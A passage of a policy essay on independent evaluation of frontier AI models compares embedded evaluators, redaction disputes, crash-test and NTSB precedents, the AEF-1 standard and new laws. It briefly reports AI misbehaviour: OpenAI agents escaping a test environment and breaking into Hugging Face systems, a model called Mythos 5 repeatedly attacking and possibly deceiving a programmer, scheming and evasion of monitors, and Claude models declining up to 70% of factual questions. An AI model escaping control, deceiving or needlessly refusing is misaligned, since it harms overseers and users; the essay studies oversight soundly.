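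Both sides can cite OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", which is hard to reconcile with access to a single model. But the word "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and the promise covered only the first of two stages, so OpenAI might argue that it always meant to give broader access later. Readers can't settle the question from a social media post and a one-word denial. They would need to see the clause of the agreement that defines the scope, and publishing it would reveal little that a rival could use.

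A narrow assessment can still be good. OpenAI announced from the start that METR's first assessment would cover only its largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The announcement made the scope clear, so its readers won't expect METR to vouch for all of OpenAI's models. Narrowing an assessment after announcing it is worse, because the company has already received credit for the broader version.

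Apollo can also be criticised for agreeing to the pilot. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access. Apollo later acknowledged that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible evaluation, but went ahead. That decision was defensible, since a pilot may lead to better terms and an evaluator who is not embedded learns even less. The risk is that the company can advertise the evaluator's presence before there is anything to report.

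However, Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Without it, Meinke might have had to keep quiet until the pilot ended, and the public would have gone on assuming that Apollo was checking all four claims.

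### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic argues that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. It presents embedded evaluators as the solution, because they can see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions without publishing the secrets. A company that expected evaluators to publish everything they saw would also have good reason to show them less.

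Keeping details from rivals is partly a safety measure. If METR had published exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, other developers could have copied the methods, and the acceleration that worried METR would have spread. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in November, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated it while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

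The House of Commons committee on business and science then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give MPs the full report or the omitted information (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

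The refusal is harder to justify than the original redactions. MPs don't train AI models, so giving them the evidence would not directly help a competitor. Anthropic could reply that secrets tend to leak as more people learn them. But commercial secrecy and slowing down rivals both give Anthropic a reason to redact, and someone who hasn't read the missing passages can't tell which mattered in each case.

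METR has a sensible method for judging redactions. In its March review, it asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR found the reasons for the risk report's five redactions broadly appropriate, though it would have labelled one differently. It thought publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

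By the same standard, the November redactions did serious damage. Anthropic may have had equally good reasons for them, but this time they covered the evidence that had most influenced METR. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on METR "much more than would be ideal".

Seeing the evidence behind an evaluator's findings matters more when the evaluator's methods are not well established. People can trust a car's crash rating without reading the data because the test is public and researchers have compared its results with deaths on the road. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm. Evaluators therefore have to use judgment, and other researchers can't improve on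 that judgment or turn it into a standard unless they see what it was based on. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Readers can judge a finding without seeing everything a company keeps confidential. To judge METR's claim about acceleration, they would need to know what METR measured, how uncertain the result was, which other explanations it considered, and why it rejected them. METR could publish most of the information about its measurements and the result's uncertainty. Anthropic most heavily redacted the reasons for attributing the increase to AI, some of which probably could not be published without describing how Anthropic does its research.

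Hidden evidence is a bigger problem when the verdict is reassuring. As with Gujarat's pollution auditors, an unwelcome verdict is easier to believe than a welcome one. An evaluator has little to gain from wrongly annoying the company that grants it access, so METR's statement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold is fairly credible even with much of the evidence missing. That statement may not be entirely unwelcome to Anthropic, since a faster pace of research may also impress investors. But Anthropic wants evaluators to conclude that the risk is low, so readers most need to see the evidence for that verdict.

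## Which arrangements keep both sides honest?

An evaluator's contract settles part of a dispute before anyone runs a test. The rules of a crash-test programme or an accident investigation do the same, and people have had decades to learn where those rules fail. These arrangements differ mainly in who sets the test and when, who selects and pays the tester, who sees the raw data, who may publish, who settles disagreements, and what follows from an adverse finding.

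The table compares four older arrangements with one from AI. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, handles reports of software flaws. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. The last column covers the 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

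| | Crash ratings | NTSB | CERT/CC | Adversarial collaboration | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the test, and when? | Rating body, often years ahead | Investigators, after the accident | Whoever finds the flaw | Both opponents, before the study | Each company, mostly using tests it already had |
| Who selects and pays the tester? | Insurers, motoring groups, governments, sometimes makers | US government | Researchers volunteer; US government funds CERT/CC | The opponents, often with a grant | The companies |
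| Who sees the raw data? | Rating body and maker | NTSB and the parties, later mostly the public | Researcher, CERT/CC and developer | Both opponents | Each company sees its own tests |
| Who may publish? | Rating body | Only the NTSB, until it finishes | Everyone, after a delay | Both, usually together | Both |
| Who settles disagreements? | Rating body | Board members, by vote | Nobody | Predictions agreed in advance, sometimes an arbiter | Nobody |
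| What follows from an adverse finding? | A worse rating and perhaps lost sales | Recommendations that companies may ignore | A public notice | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

### Crash tests with published rules

Euro NCAP and IIHS publish the speeds, barriers, dummies and injury limits they use, so a carmaker can run the same test in its own laboratory before a model goes on sale. IIHS normally buys its cars from dealers. Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously or picks them at random, which stops a maker from preparing a special one. A maker may pay for Euro NCAP to test its model, but it can't choose the individual car.

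Carmakers can object before the rules are final and again after a test. Euro NCAP discusses its plans with the industry and announces them years ahead, and since 2026 it has followed a three-year cycle of rule changes. After a test, the carmaker sees the data and can point out mistakes, but the rating body makes the final decision.

In 2017 IIHS gave the Tesla Model S its second-best rating, "acceptable", in the small-overlap test. The seat belt had let the dummy move so far forward that its head hit the steering wheel hard through the airbag. Tesla changed the belts, but the same thing happened when IIHS tested a newer car. Tesla then argued that the US government's crash tests, in which the Model S had done very well, were more objective. The government did not run a small-overlap test, so both sets of results could be right. Tesla could dispute whether the test was useful, but it could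 not plausibly accuse IIHS of inventing a standard after seeing the result.

Euro NCAP has also found a way to use makers' own data without simply trusting them. In its test of how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian's head, the maker predicts a score for each of many points on the bonnet and windscreen. Euro NCAP tests a random sample of these points and scales the whole prediction by

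measured score of the sample / predicted score of the sample

For example, a carmaker might predict a total of 150 points, including 8 for the sample. If the sample earns only 7.2, the factor is 0.9 and the total falls to 135. The carmaker doesn't know in advance which points Euro NCAP will choose, so it gains nothing on average by exaggerating. An AI evaluator could check a developer's published results the same way, by repeating a random sample of the tests. It would need access to the same version of the model, with the same settings.

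Developers can game fixed rules, as the small SUVs with only one strengthened side showed. Rating bodies can limit this by changing the test, but then ratings from different years aren't directly comparable. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although it had not become more dangerous. Euro NCAP had raised its requirements, and Fiat had barely updated the car.

### Helping the investigator, but keeping quiet

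The NTSB often needs help from the company whose product crashed. It can make that company a "party" to the investigation, which lets the company's engineers help collect and examine the evidence. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. A party may submit proposed conclusions for the public record, but it may not release investigative information before the NTSB does.

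On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla became a party to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation but released crash data without permission. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, warned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 6 April, and Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay in the investigation. Tesla issued another statement around 10 April. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB called the statement "incomplete, analytical in nature" and speculative about the cause, and confirmed that Tesla was no longer a party (NTSB, 2018).

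Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that it did so to pre-empt its removal. Tesla objected that the ban on releasing information about Autopilot "fundamentally affects public safety negatively", according to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*. It also accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" (Fortune, 2018).

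Tesla was right that silence can be dangerous, because people kept using Autopilot while the NTSB investigated, which took until February 2020. But Tesla used its April statement to defend itself, not to warn drivers. It blamed Huang for not paying attention even though the car had given him several warnings. In a preliminary report that June, the NTSB revealed that those warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had sped up in the last three seconds. In its final report, the NTSB faulted both Autopilot, which had steered the car out of its lane, and Huang, who had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention.

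Removing a company from an NTSB investigation is a fairly weak punishment. Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) noted that Tesla might lose early access to some of the investigators' information, but the company was also free to talk. In 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed an open investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information but kept the company as a party. Boeing lost the main benefit of that status without gaining the freedom to publish.

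The NTSB also can't make a company act on its findings. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to keep drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads the systems were not designed for. Five replied, but at the meeting on Huang's death, Sumwalt said Tesla had not answered in 881 days.

A company with privileged access may also steer the investigation towards its own explanation. Including parties with conflicting interests helps protect against this. After USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing suggested that the pilots had moved the rudder the wrong way, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder itself. Each side had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's account. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command.

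AI has had at least one investigation of this kind, after OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Unlike the NTSB, which has the legal power to demand evidence, they depended on OpenAI's permission.

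### A go-between for security flaws

The US Defense Department's research agency founded CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. A researcher can go to CERT/CC if a developer doesn't answer, or if a flaw affects too many companies to contact individually. CERT/CC tells the developers about the flaw and normally publishes it after 45 days, half of Google's 90-day limit, whether or not they have a fix.

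A CERT/CC notice lists each company's products as affected, not affected or unknown, and the company can add a statement, so readers see the accusation and the reply together. A company also can't easily keep its name out of the notice by not answering. But CERT/CC can't make anyone produce a fix, and it can misjudge the remedy. When researchers revealed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in most modern processors in January 2018, CERT/CC first advised replacing the processor, then soon changed its advice to installing updates.

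The CVE catalogue handles disagreements in a similar way. If a developer denies that a listed flaw is a vulnerability, the organisation responsible for the record can label it "disputed" instead of deleting it. MITRE did this with the curl bug that Stenberg complained about in 2023, adding a note that many people saw no direct security impact on curl's users and that the remaining danger was not especially plausible. Stenberg wanted the record deleted, so he got only part of what he asked for.

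A disputed finding may still be true. In early 2023 the makers of KeePass, a password manager, rejected a report that an intruder could change its settings to export every stored password in readable form. They argued that an intruder who could alter those settings already had enough control of the computer to do worse. That is a reasonable argument about what the program is supposed to protect against, but they soon changed KeePass to ask for the master password before every export, a small inconvenience for users.

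The label keeps either side from erasing the other's account, but a trivial complaint and a serious one can carry the same word for years, and a security team that relies on an automatic scanner may never see the explanatory note. An AI version would be more useful if it also stated what each side disputed, such as the accuracy of the test, the exposure or the size of the harm.

### Opponents who design the test together

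The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term "adversarial collaboration" for a better way to settle scientific disputes. Opponents design an experiment together instead of attacking each other's, and write down beforehand what each expects. A neutral person may run the experiment or settle arguments.

A good example dates from the 1980s. Miriam Erez had found that people performed better when they helped to set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. They ran experiments together, with Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as go-between. The main cause of their different results turned out to be how the experimenters spoke to people. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had given brief instructions. Both sets of results were accurate, but neither researcher had realised how much this difference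 mattered.

But opponents don't always accept the result. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on the predictions before a group of laboratories tested them by measuring brain activity in 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of each theory, but supporters of both found reasons to keep their theories. The study still made it harder for either side to pretend it had expected the result.

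AISI and Anthropic could use this method to settle their disagreement over why Mythos 5 kept attacking. Suppose they restart the task with notes that omit the earlier attack. Anthropic's theory of momentum might predict a new attack in 10% of runs, and AISI's theory of motivated reasoning might predict an attack in 60%. If the model then attacked in 3 of 20 runs, that result would be about 4,500 times as likely under Anthropic's prediction as under AISI's. If it attacked in 7, neither prediction would fit the result well. The two organisations could agree on the percentages in an afternoon, which would show whether their theories make different predictions.

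A tester can still register a plan alone if no opponent is willing to take part. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators register a plan before the test and justify any later departures from it. This record makes it easier to catch a tester who reports only the worst results. However, some important findings are accidental. AISI was trying to measure hacking skill when it came across evidence about whether Mythos 5 would deceive a volunteer programmer. Testers should report such findings but label them as unplanned.

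### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist so readers can compare the terms of different evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, were among the first to use the standard.

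In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also asks that funding continue after an unflattering report, which would protect evaluators from losing funding in retaliation, a risk that contracts are unlikely to mention.

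Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist has evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously employed by the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether anyone left such a job last month or will start one next month. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the job talks, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet and still completed the checklist honestly.

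Bak-Coleman also points out that the ban on control covers only the developer under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares the competitor held. His nearest real example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded evaluator after Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. An investment isn't control, and he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, applying the ban to competitors would be an easy way to close the gap.

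AEF-1 can require an evaluator to declare its shares and salaries, but the evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. Every evaluator of an unreleased model wants access to the next one, so readers would learn nothing new from a declaration of that interest. It can be removed only if someone other than the developer decides who tests next.

Readers also have to take much of the checklist on trust. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applied AEF-1 to real projects but relied on outward signs of access and independence because the contract terms were not public. Evaluators could make a simple improvement by publishing the contract with the checklist, leaving out anything confidential.

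### Testing the developer's own claims

AEF-1 doesn't determine what an evaluator should test. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The paper's four claims concern scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They cover training, demanding tests, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning, and OpenAI later listed the same four for Apollo's pilot.

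This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which commits in advance to a claim that a failure would contradict. If a company has claimed that its models never attempted subversion during internal use, it can't dismiss a clear example as rare. It can only dispute whether the example counts as subversion, so the claim also needs to define subversion.

Some of the four claims are easier to check than others. One example would disprove "never attempted", but proving it is practically impossible, since even a very large sample can miss a rare failure. The claim that developers would detect subversive reasoning is easier to test, because an evaluator can plant examples in the records and count how many the developer's monitors catch. But planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

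A developer that wrote its own claims could choose vague or trivial ones. Apollo's fixed list of four claims reduces that risk, but it could also narrow the investigation. A model can do serious harm without subverting its developer, for instance by following a criminal's instructions, and the list doesn't cover that. Evaluators should therefore be free to report problems outside the list.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

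In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results that August, with no outside body involved.

Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which is reassuring about the testers because they had no commercial reason to make those results up. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request, but worse than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.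 Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but was concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with misuse.

The comparisons are less reliable than they look. Some of OpenAI's tests reused attacks that people had developed against particular models, from a set built to probe weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude might have resisted those attacks and still been vulnerable to others, so the tests could have overstated its resistance. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

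When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, OpenAI warned that its tests were designed to be difficult and "should not be interpreted as being directly representative of real-world misbehavior". Developers often say this to outside testers, but here OpenAI said it about a rival's results as well as its own. Anthropic said it aimed to develop good practice for this kind of testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

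Rivals have the skill to test each other and a reason to look for faults. They also have reasons to go easy, because each can retaliate in the next round and a public exchange can make both look responsible. In OpenAI's exchange with a rival, neither company could inspect the other's training records or monitoring. The models tested were already on sale, so the exchange could not influence their release, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results appeared. Such exchanges would be more useful if an outside body chose the tests and the companies ran them before each major release.

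### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or when a company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

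The second exception makes the definition of a qualified evaluator very important. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what the requirements should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It later presented a report on the discussion (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). A strict definition would keep out evaluators who depend on developers, but it would also make it easier for a company to say it could find no qualified evaluator.

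California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can report that there was no outside involvement. Lawmakers dropped a proposal for compulsory audits before passing the bill.

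New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made after its signing brought it close to California's law, so it also requires companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. Disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can ask why one company allowed outside tests and another did not.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. Auditing compliance is different from testing a model, because an auditor could find that a company had followed its safety framework perfectly even if the framework called for weak tests. The developer also chooses the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals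 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes further state and federal bills, so these differences may not last.

### Do AI companies act on what evaluators find?

An honest evaluation does little good if nobody responds to it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for responses to outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations, and classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

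Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

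Companies may have acted on some of the 154 significant findings (86%) that have no documented response. A developer may have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of all significant findings. The study can't show whether the true figure is closer to 57% or to the documented 14%. Some findings may also have concerned models that the developer was about to replace.

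Google's Project Zero has a much better record, with developers fixing 97% of the flaws it reports within the 90-day limit and grace period. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because software flaws usually have a definite patch, unlike a model's tendency to deceive. Project Zero also keeps a list of what it reported and when a fix appeared. Hardly anyone keeps such a list for AI evaluations, which is partly why an AI company that doesn't respond publicly to one rarely has to explain itself.

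Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an embedded evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. A senior employee would be formally responsible, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. A company could still reject a recommendation, but only publicly. A later evaluator could check whether the promised changes had worked.

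### How good is the evidence for each design?

Support for a design is experimental if someone compared randomly chosen groups with and without it, statistical if it comes from many recorded outcomes, and case-based if it comes from a few examples.

| Design | Type of support | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat checks | Experimental, from Gujarat's factories | Someone must fund and supervise the pool |
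| Published crash tests | Statistical | Makers design cars to suit the test |
| Party system | Case-based | Embargoes can delay warnings |
| CERT/CC and "disputed" records | Case-based | Disagreements stay unresolved |
| Adversarial collaboration | Case-based | Needs willing opponents and takes time |
| Embedded evaluators under AEF-1 | Case-based, with very few cases | Evaluators may become too close to the company |
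| Testing developers' claims | No completed AI case yet | Problems outside the claims may go unnoticed |
| Rivals testing each other | One case | Rivals may go easy on each other |

Even the better grades need some care. Statistical evidence shows that cars with good crash ratings protect people better, but nobody has compared similar programmes with and without published rules or anonymous car purchases, so it is unclear whether those features made the testers more honest. The Gujarat experiment did measure honesty, but in factories, where the readings were simple and a second person could repeat them within weeks. An AI evaluator's judgment about whether a model might escape human control is much harder to repeat.

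The case for embedded evaluators rests on a few promising examples. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. An outsider who could only send questions to Claude would almost certainly have missed them. But a successful three-week visit is little evidence about the risk of capture, which may grow as evaluators spend years beside the people they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also places inspectors on site, normally moves them within seven years. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, mainly to protect the company's secrets, but a delay before an evaluator could join the company would also make a job offer less tempting.

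None of the AI arrangements adopts the part of Gujarat's reform that took the choice of auditor away from the factory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. Its claim that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they choose is nearly true for unreleased models and internal records, but it overstates the problem overall, since GAO tested four chatbots without asking permission.

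A clearinghouse would have problems of its own. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of these people have worked for AI companies or hope to. If those companies funded the clearinghouse, they could threaten to stop. If a government funded it, that government might prefer some results to others, as the evaluation of DeepSeek suggested.

The clearinghouse could at least test whether its rules worked. For some models, it could assign one evaluator at random, let the developer choose another, and give both the same access. A third team could then repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. If the evaluators chosen by developers reported fewer problems than the repeat tests found, and the randomly assigned evaluators did not, the result would be similar to the one in Gujarat.
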